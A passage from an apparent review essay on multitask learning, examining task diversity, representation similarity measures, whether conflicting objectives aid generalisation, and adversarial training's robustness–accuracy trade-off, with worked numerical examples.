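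Park's explanation separates the forward pass, in which the network turns a question into an answer, from the backward pass, in which training works out how to change each weight. In the forward pass, the seven tasks seem to share one map. But the weight changes need not go through that map, so a representation can be modular in use without being modular during training. For example, the easiest way to correct an answer about distance may be to write the new city into directions that only the distance calculation uses, which leaves the other tasks without the information.

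This is a hypothesis about the cause, since Park found a correlation and did not trace the weight changes. The single-task networks trained on distance had the least typical representations, and the similarity between two single-task networks partly predicted how well fine-tuning on one task carried over to the other. Park does not claim that making the representations more similar would fix the problem. The link between an unusual representation and harm to other tasks also rests on one task out of seven. Perimeter questions did no comparable damage even though perimeters are sums of distances, so a task's subject matter doesn't show whether it will harm other tasks.

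The new cities fit on the same map, and the correct answers to the old tasks stayed the same. One task therefore interfered with what the network had learned from the others even though the tasks required no trade-off.

### More tasks, less practice at each

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tasks more widely. They built one world of whole numbers, with tasks such as addition and finding the greatest common divisor, and another of permutations, which are reorderings of a list. A typical permutation task is to count the descents, the places where a smaller entry follows a larger one, so the list 3, 1, 4, 2 has two. They trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks for the same total number of steps. If the tasks had equal shares, a network saw about 160,000 examples of each task when there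 were eight and 80,000 when there were sixteen.

Linear probes then measured how well the networks' internal representations predicted properties the networks had never been trained on. In transformers trained on whole numbers, the probes explained 20% of the variation after one task and 37% after sixteen. A simpler type of network showed no such trend. For permutations, the figure rose from 21% with one task to 31% with eight and was 30% with sixteen. A transformer with random weights scored 21.5%, so most of the sixteen-task score did not depend on training, which added less than nine percentage points.

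To test whether the whole-number transformers could also use this information to learn a new task, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned them on twenty examples of the predecessor task, in which the answer to n is n − 1.

| Earlier training | Included "successor" (n + 1)? | Accuracy on "predecessor" |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% |
| 4 tasks | No | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks | Yes | 72% |
| The same 8 without successor | No | 17% |
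| 16 tasks | Yes | 21% |
| 16 tasks, twice as many steps | Yes | 36% |

Removing a single closely related task eliminates most of the jump between four and eight tasks, which suggests that the jump came mainly from that task rather than from variety. The 17% is also uncertain, because the three networks behind it varied widely. The eight-task network did poorly on new tasks that had no such close relative in the training set, scoring 8% on modular addition, under 1% on least common multiples, and 0% on sorting.

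The last row of the table is a matched-exposure control, in which the sixteen-task network trained for twice as many steps and so saw as many examples of each task as the eight-task network. Accuracy rose from 21% to 36%, so having fewer examples of each task explains part of the shortfall, but 36% is still only half the eight-task network's 72%. The other eight tasks may have interfered with the useful ones or taken up limited capacity. The experiment doesn't show which, but it does show that adding perfectly compatible tasks can lower accuracy even when each task gets as many examples as before. Without the extra steps, accuracy on addition, which both networks trained on, fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen.

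In the permutation experiments, testing only a low learning rate would have exaggerated the benefit of pretraining. After twenty examples of each new property, networks pretrained on sixteen tasks reached 34% accuracy, compared with 17% for those pretrained on one. But networks without pretraining also reached 34%, at a higher learning rate. When compared at the same rate, pretraining on sixteen tasks raised accuracy by 12 percentage points at the low rate and 3 at the high one.

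Meng and colleagues also found less convergence than Park did. Networks trained on one permutation property had an average CKA of 0.14 if the properties were mathematically related and 0.09 if they were not. With four properties each, the averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.36, but they did not rise steadily with the number of related properties. Training on more tasks may well have made these networks more alike too, but their average CKA stayed far below 0.85. One likely reason is that two coordinates are enough to answer every question about a city, while a permutation of thirty items has no such short summary. Different tasks can depend on different aspects of the permutation, so there may be no single representation for the networks to converge on.

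The single-property networks still shared some structure that an ordinary comparison on identical inputs would miss. The descents of a permutation correspond exactly to another property, called recoils, of its inverse (the permutation that undoes it). When Meng and colleagues fed permutations to the descents network and their inverses to the recoils network, the two representations became more similar. The appropriate transformation increased similarity for all eight related pairs, and a mismatched one did worse each time.

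### What the training tasks span

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both the benefit of task variety and its limit in one case. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input, without any change to the network's weights. Here the network sees pairs (x, y) that follow a rule y = w · x, plus noise, and has to predict y for a new x. Each list of coefficients w defines a task.

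In the varied condition, w comes from one of two groups. Each group uses only some of the possible directions for w, and the groups have some directions in common. In the comparison condition, w comes from a single group that uses all the same directions at once. Both networks have the same things to learn, but the varied one learns them faster. A shared direction turns up in both groups, so it gets twice the training signal of the others and the network learns it first. That raises a scale factor which all the directions use, and the remaining ones then follow quickly. If κ is the share of directions that the groups have in common, the ratio of the main part of the training time to that in the comparison condition is about

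(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ).

When four of twelve directions are shared, κ is 1/3 and the ratio is 0.85, a saving of about 15%. The saving never exceeds about 17%, and it is zero if the groups share everything or nothing. The formula comes from a one-layer network with simplified attention and very small starting weights, and it approximates how the directions grow together. Kwon and colleagues also saw faster learning in a small GPT-2-style transformer, so the effect isn't confined to the simplified model.

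The result on generalisation concerns tasks that training never produced. Suppose the two groups have no directions in common and each w comes from one group or the other, never a mixture. At test time, w is a mixture. Given a long enough list of examples, the trained network's error falls to σ², the noise in the answers, which no predictor could avoid. But if the test tasks tilt out of the training directions altogether, by an angle θ, the error becomes

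q sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the number of directions that training covered. With ten directions and a tilt of 30 degrees, that is 2.5 more than the noise, and longer lists of examples do not reduce it. The GPT-2-style model followed the same pattern.

The test mixtures were new, but they were "out-of-distribution" only in a loose sense because every ingredient had appeared in training. The number of groups matters only through the directions they cover, so adding tasks within the same span would leave the formula unchanged. Vafidis and colleagues similarly needed tasks that span the hidden variables. Kwon and colleagues measured prediction error and learning speed, but did not probe the transformer's internal representations.

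Their tasks can also seem to conflict, since the same x has different right answers under different w. A single network can get them all right because the examples in the input show which rule applies. Without those examples, it would have to compromise between the answers.

### The kind of task matters more than the number

The predecessor experiment suggested that a task's content can matter more than how many other tasks are trained with it. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, tested this in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave the model the Python code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked for several different inputs that would produce it. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, used a program to check its answers, and kept the number of functions equal across comparisons. The 18 training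 functions were all many-to-one, meaning that different inputs can give the same output.

On six new functions of similar difficulty, the trained model scored about 91%. It usually worked backwards through the code to find the digits, a strategy Pang and Wang call derivation. They then made the problems harder by asking for more answers, using longer strings, or introducing functions whose input and output differ in length. On problems of this last kind, accuracy fell to 6%. The model often went back to guessing whole strings and checking them, and used derivation in only 48% of attempts, compared with 85% on the ordinary problems.

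Adding 18 more many-to-one functions to the training did not help, but adding 18 one-to-one functions did, even though these have only one correct input and so look less like the test problems. With the one-to-one functions, average accuracy on the hardest problems over three runs rose from 5% to 22%, and the use of derivation rose from 48% to 93%. Accuracy on the ordinary problems barely changed.

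Pang and Wang attribute this to how often guessing is rewarded. If a six-digit output comes from a one-to-one function, only one of a million possible inputs is correct, so guessing almost never works. With a many-to-one function, several inputs can be correct, so guessing works more often. Adding one-to-one functions therefore makes derivation more clearly the better strategy, and the model keeps using it on harder problems. Two other changes that made guessing less successful, a shorter limit on answer length and extra restrictions on the digits, also increased derivation, but neither gave the best overall accuracy. When one-to-one functions made up three quarters of the training, the model used derivation most often but was less accurate than with an even mixture, partly because it made more mistakes in carrying out the derivation.

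This difference may also appear in the models' activations. In the first model, a linear probe could predict which strategy the model would use from activations at the very start of its reasoning, before it had gone through the code. In the model with mixed training, the probe beat its baseline only after the model had analysed the function. The baseline accounted for how often each strategy occurs with each function, so the probe couldn't beat it just by recognising the function. This fits the idea that mixed training taught the model to choose a strategy based on the problem, but the probe does not show that the activations caused the choice. The experiments also depend on a suitable starting model. Pang and Wang excluded one that learned the ordinary problems too poorly and another that had almost mastered them after 20 steps.

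Myren, Parikh and Klein (2026), in *Meta-Learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*, found a similar pattern in earthquake recordings. Each of their 243 tasks was to detect a faint simulated signal in real background noise, with the kind of earthquake and the structure of the ground differing between tasks. They used meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt to a new task from a few examples, and compared two ways of choosing the training tasks. One picked every task equally often, and the other balanced the choice across groups of similar tasks so that near-duplicates did not dominate.

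Choosing more diverse training tasks made the networks worse on held-out simulated tasks but better on real earthquakes from another collection. The increase in diversity was the same in both cases, but it made the training tasks less like the simulated test tasks and more like the real earthquakes. With only two test collections, this result is only suggestive, and Myren and colleagues did not vary the number of tasks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that diversity helps for its own sake.

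Pang and Wang's one-to-one functions looked less like the test problems but shared their method of solution, so similarity to the test does not fully explain the results either. A shared method is harder to recognise in advance than a resemblance between inputs, which makes "choose relevant tasks" less useful advice than it sounds.

### What similarity scores can miss

Several of these experiments rely on CKA, which gives more weight to whatever makes activations vary most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) shows that what varies most can differ greatly from what a network computes. In the paper's simplest experiment, a network receives 32 binary digits and has to report an easy feature, the value of a single digit, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other digits is odd. The network learns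 to report both perfectly on new inputs, so both matter equally to its output, but the easy feature accounts for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

Only the easy feature was visible in a plot of the first two principal components. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just those two components, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one, which needed at least four components. The imbalance came partly from the order of learning, since training the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. It also arose because a network can compute a hard feature through many different intermediate steps, so the related activity is spread over more patterns.

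This bias can reverse which networks score as more similar. Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on various pairs of features, using a measure related to CKA that, like CKA, depends on which activations vary most. Two networks that both computed hard odd-or-even features could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. The bias isn't universal. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured hard features.

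Park's networks could therefore carry out their tasks very differently despite a CKA of 0.85. The coordinates may account for most of the score, while the calculations specific to each task occupy directions with little variation. Park's explanation for the failed integration of new cities involves such directions, which neither the principal components nor the probe revealed. A linear probe is less vulnerable to this problem because it can read a feature that accounts for little of the variation. The fine-tuning test was more revealing than CKA or the linear probe because it showed what the network could do with the map.

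The bias can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues took a network that had learned both features and trained new classifiers on top of it, using a label that either feature could predict. The more reliably both features predicted the label, the more the classifiers favoured the easy one.

### Compatible tasks throughout

These experiments are reasonable evidence that training a network on several tasks with a common hidden structure can give it a more regular representation of that structure. Whether this helps with a new task depends heavily on the tasks involved. None of the experiments tests whether conflict helps, because in each one a single network could in principle have satisfied all the training tasks. The harm from distance questions and the losses with sixteen tasks arose from training or limited capacity, so combining tasks can do harm even when the tasks don't conflict.

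Park's world could be used to test directly whether conflict between objectives matters. One network could learn distances and angles from the same map. A second could learn distances from two maps that place the cities differently, with nothing in the question to indicate which map applies. A third could learn from the same two maps, but with a marker in each question identifying the map, which makes the objectives compatible again. The second and third networks would have the same cities, number of questions and answers, and differ only in whether their objectives conflict. If conflict improves representations, the second should do better than the third when both learn new cities.

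## Does conflict between objectives improve generalisation, or only cost performance?

Most research on multitask learning treats conflict between objectives as a nuisance, and much of it develops methods for removing that conflict. Dai and Xiao argue that conflict is useful in itself. They contend that opposing gradients act as a regulariser (anything in training that reduces overfitting), that contradictory measures leave many near-optimal models to choose from, and that a second measure stops a model from relying on shortcuts.

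### Opposing gradients as a regulariser

The claim about gradients starts from geometry. The sum of two gradients has the squared length

‖g₁ + g₂‖² = ‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + 2 g₁ · g₂,

so when the dot product is negative, the combined step is shorter. Dai and Xiao conclude that conflict prevents any one loss from dominating the updates. The steps do get shorter, but one loss can still dominate. If the gradients are (10, 0) and (−1, 0), their sum is (9, 0), and training follows the first loss while the second gets worse. A lower learning rate would also shorten the steps.

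As evidence, Dai and Xiao cite Yu and colleagues, who did measure conflict, over the first 100 iterations of training on two robot-arm tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button. Until the network began to learn the second task, conflict often came with gradients of very unequal size, which fits Yu and colleagues' account of when conflict does damage. Their method, PCGrad, removes the conflict.

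PCGrad removes conflict, so an improvement of any size from using it is not evidence that conflict helps. Dai and Xiao nevertheless count its results as a benefit of conflict. They write that on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, it raised the score for labelling objects by 2.3 points and cut the error in judging depth by 0.04 metres. The main NYUv2 comparison by Yu and colleagues, which has three tasks instead of two, gives different figures. Adding PCGrad to the same network and weighting scheme raised the labelling score from 17.67 to 20.17 and lowered the depth error from 0.5927 to 0.5904.

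Dai and Xiao also cite a theoretical bound on the error on new data, which they say worsens only with the square root of k, presumably the number of objectives. The bound describes a drawback of adding objectives and doesn't show that adding them improves robustness.

In one simple case, the effect of conflict can be worked out exactly. Suppose a network has one output f, and two objectives give it different targets, y₁ and y₂, for the same input. With ȳ as the average of the targets,

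(f − y₁)² + (f − y₂)² = 2(f − ȳ)² + (y₁ − y₂)²/2.

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so the gradient is the same as for a single objective with the averaged target. With the usual classification loss, training on two contradictory labels likewise amounts to training on one blended label. Blended labels can reduce overfitting. Label smoothing, a common technique that Xin and colleagues used in their translation experiments, blends labels by shifting a little weight from the right answer to the others. Conflict of this kind may therefore help a little, but a single objective could help just as much. The algebra doesn't cover conflicts between different kinds of loss, such as accuracy and privacy.

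### More models to choose from

The second claim is about the set of near-optimal models, which statisticians call the Rashomon set. Dai and Xiao argue that conflicting objectives produce a front of acceptable models. A company could then switch to a fairer or more interpretable model without losing accuracy, or combine several models' predictions by vote.

The two-weight example shows what is right and wrong about this. With L₁ and L₃ together, every total from 1 to 2 is Pareto optimal, so the conflict does create more solutions in that formal sense. But suppose a usable model has to keep both losses below 0.1. L₁ then requires a total below 1.32 and L₃ a total above 1.68, so no usable model exists. (As printed, Dai and Xiao's definition of near-optimal admits every model, because it only requires that some model be no more than ε better on each measure, and any model passes when compared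 with itself. They presumably mean a comparison with models on the Pareto front.)

Even where a large set of good models exists, the advantages come from having several models and don't show that any one network has better features. Dai and Xiao also cite a study of 18 real datasets by Bell and colleagues, which found many models that nearly satisfied several fairness measures that are incompatible in theory. Since the measures hardly conflicted in practice, conflict is a less likely source of any benefit.

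### Rival measures and shortcuts

The claim about shortcuts is more plausible, because a second objective can keep the loss high when an easy feature would otherwise end learning early, as in the work on gradient starvation. In one of their two examples, Dai and Xiao report that training a medical imaging model with a privacy constraint improved performance by 5% on scans from an outside hospital and reduced it by 2% on the original test set. But privacy training usually limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds noise, which would reduce memorisation whether or not privacy conflicted with accuracy.

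Dai and Xiao's other example is a text classifier that had to judge sentiment accurately without depending on gender, and that supposedly did better on new kinds of text. They cite a 2016 paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro, which they describe earlier in the same essay as a method for adjusting a model's predictions after training. That leaves the model's features unchanged, so it can't have removed a shortcut from them.

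### How methods remove conflict

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun applied to neural networks in 2018, looks for a direction that lowers every loss at once. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, describe how it works. For two tasks, it considers every weighted average of the gradients,

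g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂, with α between 0 and 1,

and picks the shortest one. If g isn't zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. If g is zero, no direction lowers both, and the algorithm stops.

PCGrad leaves the gradients alone unless their dot product is negative. If it is negative, PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

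and likewise for g₂, using the original g₁. It then adds the two results. With more than two tasks, it goes through the other tasks in random order.

In the earlier example with compatible losses, the gradients at (0, 1.2) were g₁ = (0.4, 0.4) and g₂ = (−6.8, 3.4). Their dot product is −1.36. PCGrad changes g₁ to (0.24, 0.48), which is perpendicular to g₂, and changes g₂ to (−5.1, 5.1), which is perpendicular to g₁. A step of size 0.01 then has these effects:

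| Method | Combined gradient | L₁ after the step | L₂ after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step | – | 0.0400 | 2.890 |
| Plain sum | (−6.40, 3.80) | 0.0511 | 2.353 |
| PCGrad | (−4.86, 5.58) | 0.0372 | 2.393 |
| MGDA | (0.20, 0.48) | 0.0373 | 2.887 |

The plain sum lowers L₂ the most but raises L₁. PCGrad gives up a little of the progress on L₂ to avoid this. MGDA barely changes L₂, because the shortest average lies close to the smaller gradient. (In practice, users of MGDA usually rescale the gradients first.)

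These methods can't remove a real trade-off between losses, such as the one between L₁ and L₃. Between totals of 1 and 2, the gradients are exactly opposed, so MGDA's weighted average of them is zero and PCGrad's projection removes both. Both methods therefore stop at the first point they reach on the front, whereas minimising the plain sum would continue to 1.5. Yu and colleagues expect PCGrad to stop this way only rarely in real training, because each step uses a random sample of the data and the sampled gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposite.

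In early results, PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in one set of simulated robot-arm tasks and about 70% of the tasks in a set of 50, while ordinary joint training solved fewer than half of the tasks in each. If these gains had held up, they would have been evidence that conflict between objectives is harmful.

### Ordinary weighted sums do as well

Kurin and colleagues tested PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods against the plain sum of the losses on overlapping digits, faces, street scenes and the same robot-arm tasks. They gave every method standard regularisation, such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. None consistently beat the plain sum. On the robot-arm tasks, the plain sum caught up once they had stabilised training with ordinary techniques such as better scaling of the rewards. A run on 50 robot tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than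 a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

Kurin and colleagues think this is because the special methods are themselves regularisers. MGDA and PCGrad can stop at points where the total loss could still fall, which has a similar effect to ending training early. When the other regularisation was removed from the face experiment, the special methods delayed overfitting, much as a penalty on large weights did. The unregularised plain sum brought the training loss on each of the 40 tasks close to its minimum, so conflict was not stopping the network from fitting them. Another method randomly drops parts of the gradients where tasks disagree, and they found that it worked about as well when it ignored the disagreement.

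This is nearly the opposite of Dai and Xiao's account. A regularising effect exists, but it appears in methods designed to reduce conflict, and ordinary techniques can replace it.

Xin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different comparison. They trained small networks to translate English into French and Chinese, varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, and plotted the resulting trade-off. The results of each special method fell on the same curve as these ordinary mixtures. In most runs, the weights the methods gave the tasks hardly changed during training. On street scenes, the methods did clearly worse than well-chosen fixed weights.

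The two papers disagree about how much the choice of loss weights matters. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were enough with proper regularisation. Xin and colleagues found that on street scenes, most of the best networks gave object labelling less than 20% of the weight, because its loss was about ten times the depth loss.

Xin and colleagues also show why earlier papers could find an advantage. Published error rates for MGDA on the 40 face attributes range from 8.25% to 10.82%. In the team's own tests, learning rate and regularisation affected results far more than the choice of method did. Many published figures also appeared to come from the validation data, which researchers use to choose settings, and results there were better than on untouched test data.

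Later work has mostly accepted this defence of weighted sums. *AutoScale* (2025) reports that many studies find them as good as the special methods or better, but notes that finding good weights efficiently is still an open problem. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) raises the same problem for searching over weights when there are many tasks, and instead takes its fixed weights from runs of the special methods. Those methods may therefore still be useful for choosing weights. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), however, still attributes the losses in multitask learning to conflict, and reports state-of-the-art results from a method that removes all of it.

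### Conflict does not predict test accuracy

*Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) is the most direct study of how conflict relates to generalisation. It examines whether multitask learning helps or hurts because of its effect on optimisation, the process of lowering the training loss.

One study compared single-task and multitask networks at the same training loss. On image and language tasks, whenever joint training had a large effect on a task, a gap in test performance appeared within a few passes through the data and usually persisted. In some cases, it appeared when the training loss was still a million times higher than its final value. Because the gap exists at equal training loss, any harm from conflict can't be explained simply by a network's failure to fit its training tasks.

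Training one network on several tasks can improve accuracy on some and reduce it on others. Mueller and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into 20 tasks of five classes each. Training on all 20 together lowered accuracy on fruits and vegetables by 8.8 percentage points and on outdoor scenes by 5.1, but raised it on fish by 3.5 and on large herbivores by 3.9.

One of their experiments is close to a controlled test of what a second objective adds. They divided a set of clothing pictures in half and trained a network to classify the first half. Adding the second half as another task improved accuracy on the first, but adding the same pictures with shuffled labels reduced it. The pictures and the number of training steps were the same in both cases, so neither explains the difference. But the shuffled labels contained nothing useful to learn, so the comparison doesn't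 show whether accuracy fell because the tasks conflicted or because the second task was uninformative.

Mueller and colleagues then looked for an explanation in three properties that other researchers had linked to generalisation in single-task networks:

- sharpness, or how much the loss can rise when the weights change slightly
- gradient covariance, or how much the gradients from individual examples differ from their average
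- Fisher information early in training, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in its weights

None of these properties explained which tasks gained and which lost. On CIFAR-100, joint training led to sharper solutions both for tasks that improved and for tasks that got worse. The properties also didn't explain the effects of PCGrad or MGDA. Mueller and colleagues agree with Kurin and colleagues that such methods can stop optimisation early, but found that this had little to do with which tasks improved.

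Finally, they varied conflict by training each of three CIFAR-100 tasks (flowers, fish and a group of vehicles) with random sets of 1, 4, 9 or 19 other tasks. They measured conflict as the cosine between the chosen task's gradient and the combined gradient of all the tasks, with a lower cosine meaning more conflict. More conflict went with worse values of all three properties, with absolute correlations between 0.59 and 0.83. For test accuracy, the absolute correlations were about 0.2 for flowers and vehicles and could easily have been due to chance. For fish, more conflict went with higher accuracy, with an absolute correlation of 0.76.

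The fish result comes closest in this research to supporting Dai and Xiao, but it has a serious confound. The chosen task's own gradient is part of the combined gradient, and its share shrinks as tasks are added. If n tasks have perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine between one task's gradient and the combined gradient is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. The measured averages run from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so even the lowest could come from twenty tasks with no conflict between them. Each new task also added about 2,500 photographs, so the correlation can't rule out that the benefit for fish came from more varied data.

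Mueller and colleagues have good evidence against using this measure of conflict to predict generalisation. They don't show that real trade-offs are harmless, because they never varied whether the tasks had a joint solution.

### Harm without conflict, and conflict from a lack of capacity

Later research suggests that the link between conflict and harm is weaker in some settings. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) found that joint training hurt predictions of electrical resistivity and hardness, although the average cosine between their gradients was −0.0002. The paper cites the negative sign as an explanation, but with a cosine that small, a step on one task has almost no immediate effect on the other. A lack of shared structure, which the paper also suggests, seems a better explanation. *PiKE* reports that conflict is common in vision tasks and small language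 models but rare in large language models.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) connect conflict to network size in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*. They trained tiny networks on four pairings of tasks, recorded which answers were right, and combined the results into a score borrowed from quantum physics. The score can't exceed 2 if each task's pattern of right and wrong answers is the same whichever task it is paired with. The average score over 100 runs was 2.31 for networks with three hidden neurons and exactly 2 for those with seven or more, which got every training example right. Larger image and language models showed a similar pattern.

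A network that makes no mistakes scores exactly 2 by arithmetic, so the return to 2 is less informative than it looks. The accuracies alone show that the tasks interfered in small networks but not in larger ones. This fits Xin and colleagues' finding that a larger translation network improved the whole trade-off. Wu and colleagues measured the tiny networks' accuracy on training data, so their results show that conflict lowers performance when capacity is limited, but not how it affects generalisation.

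*Suppressing Gradient Conflict for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2025) argues that different kinds of fake image produce conflicting gradients within a single task, and that this prevents detectors from benefiting from more varied fakes. By contrast, Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, found that transformers overfit when each task had its own copy of the layers with the most conflict. They see this as consistent with an earlier suggestion that conflict in the weights can act as regularisation. But separate layers also add weights and leave each task with less shared data, and either could cause overfitting. Jeong and Yoon still treat conflict as a main cause of interference, and try to remove it in the activations instead.

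### Separate training

Developers could train tasks that interfere with each other in separate networks. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (Standley et al., 2020) studied this option by dividing vision tasks among a few networks, grouping tasks that helped each other and separating those that competed. This could be more accurate than either one large network for all tasks or a separate network for each, without taking more computing time to run. The result supports sharing a network between well-matched tasks, but not between competing ones.

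Separate training can also produce a wider range of features. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers, most with similar accuracy. Some differed only in their random starting weights or settings, and others in their design, objective or training data. The more their training differed, the less their mistakes overlapped. Combining the predictions of a standard network with 76.5% accuracy and a very differently trained one with 75.5% raised accuracy to 83.4%.

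The networks also learned different features. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained a linear classifier on some of the activations from each of two networks, using no more in total than the standard network had. This mixture did better than the full set from either network, so each had learned something useful that the other lacked. To reach 76% accuracy, pairs that differed only in their starting weights needed 2,304 activations on average, while pairs that differed in training data needed 512.

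This is good evidence that different training produces complementary features, but weaker evidence that different objectives do. The most different pairs of models usually differed in both objective and data, and only two of the models in the main comparison changed the objective while keeping the data the same. The researchers also didn't train one network on both objectives, so the results don't show whether joint training would have learned both sets of features.

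Cao, Kyriakides and Vrasidas (2026), in *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures*, tried a joint objective on fixed data, using questionnaires on 757 pairs of preschool children and teachers in Cyprus. A network trained to match children with their teachers ranked the right child in its top ten 56% of the time, compared with 2% for a standard statistical summary of the answers. But it was worse than the summary at preserving groups of children with similar behaviour. Adding a second objective, predicting behaviour, partly restored these groups but made the matching worse. The dataset is small, and the network represented each person with only 64 numbers, so a larger network might have done better at both.

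### Isolating conflict

The two-map experiment suggested for Park's world would compare training with and without conflict. With the clothing pictures, researchers could also vary the degree of conflict while keeping the data, tasks, network and amount of training fixed. They could sort the pictures into ten groups in two ways that depend on different properties, such as the type of garment and its shape. Each picture would appear once with each label, with a cue to show which way of sorting applied.

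In the first version, the cue would always be right, so one network could learn both tasks perfectly. In other versions, the cue would be right 90%, 75% or 50% of the time. At 50%, it would be useless, so the network would have to compromise between the two labels. All versions would use the same pictures and equal numbers of each kind of label.

An unreliable cue also makes the labels noisier, and noise can help or hurt by itself. Each version would therefore need a control in which the cue is always right but some correct labels are replaced with random ones. The replacement rate would have to match how often the cue is wrong in the main version. The researchers would also have to tune the learning rate and regularisation separately for each version, since poor tuning has produced false gains in this field.

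The researchers could fit linear probes to the frozen networks and test them on properties that neither set of labels covered, using pictures from another source. If conflict itself improves representations, the probes should become more accurate as the cue becomes less reliable, and should outperform those fitted to the matching controls. Comparing the networks at equal training loss, as Mueller and colleagues did, wouldn't work here because conflict raises the lowest loss any network can reach.

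## Does adversarial training produce features that transfer better?

Researchers developed adversarial training to defend against pixel changes that are too small for a person to notice but can make an image classifier label a pig as an airliner. The network is trained on images altered in this way. This usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, so adversarial training is a good way to test whether conflicting demands have benefits. In 2020, two teams reported that networks trained this way often did better on new tasks even though they were worse at the original one.

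### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss L(x, y; θ), where x is an input, y its label and θ the network's weights. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each input with the highest loss that an adversary could cause by changing that input slightly:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here E means the average over the data, δ is the change to the input, and ε is the limit on the size of δ. Two common measures of that size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ℓ2 limit of 3 allows an average change of about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

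In each training step, the algorithm first holds the weights fixed and changes the image in the direction that raises the loss, usually several times, shrinking the total change if it exceeds ε. It then holds the altered image fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss on that image.

Suppose a classifier adds up two inputs with weights (1, 1), and the input (1, 0.1) should get a high score. An adversary that can change each number by 0.2 does the most damage by lowering both, to (0.8, −0.1). With logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary training step changes the weights to about (1.025, 1.002), while an adversarial step changes them to about (1.027, 0.997). The second input is weak evidence whose sign the adversary can flip, so the classifier learns to rely on it less. The two gradients are 13 degrees apart, so they do not conflict, although the two objectives may still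 lead to different final weights.

### When robustness costs accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that there can be a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each mostly noise but slightly correlated with the label.

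If 10,000 weak features each lean toward the right label by 0.03, with noise of size 1, their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An adversary who shifts every feature by 0.06 can make the weak ones lean toward the wrong label instead, and their average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, because its value is +1 or −1.

No classifier can get around this. After the attack, a typical positive example has a positive strong feature and negative weak ones. It looks exactly like an unaltered negative example whose strong feature happens to be wrong. A classifier that gets the second kind right must get the first kind wrong, and the first kind is 19 times as common. If p is the reliability of the strong feature, then

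accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × (error rate without an attack).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%. Relying on the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs. The trade-off comes from the data distribution, so more training data doesn't remove it.

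It is less clear that photographs have this structure. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because nearly identical images from different classes are too rare to show up in test sets. If so, the objectives are compatible and the loss of accuracy comes from the training methods. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly for handwritten digits. With more examples, it lowered accuracy.

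The loss of ordinary accuracy has been hard to avoid in practice. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) still describes a better balance between accuracy and robustness as a key focus of research. A model's size and design seem to help. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, lists ordinary accuracies from 67.4% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard image network with 25 million weights, to 83.9% for a transformer with 304 million.

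### Robust and non-robust features

The example with one strong and many weak features suggests a general distinction, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define for any feature f with average zero and variance 1. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

and robustly useful if this remains true under attack:

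E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

In the example, the strong feature scores 0.90 without an attack and 0.84 with one. Each weak feature drops from 0.03 to −0.03, so it is useful but non-robust.

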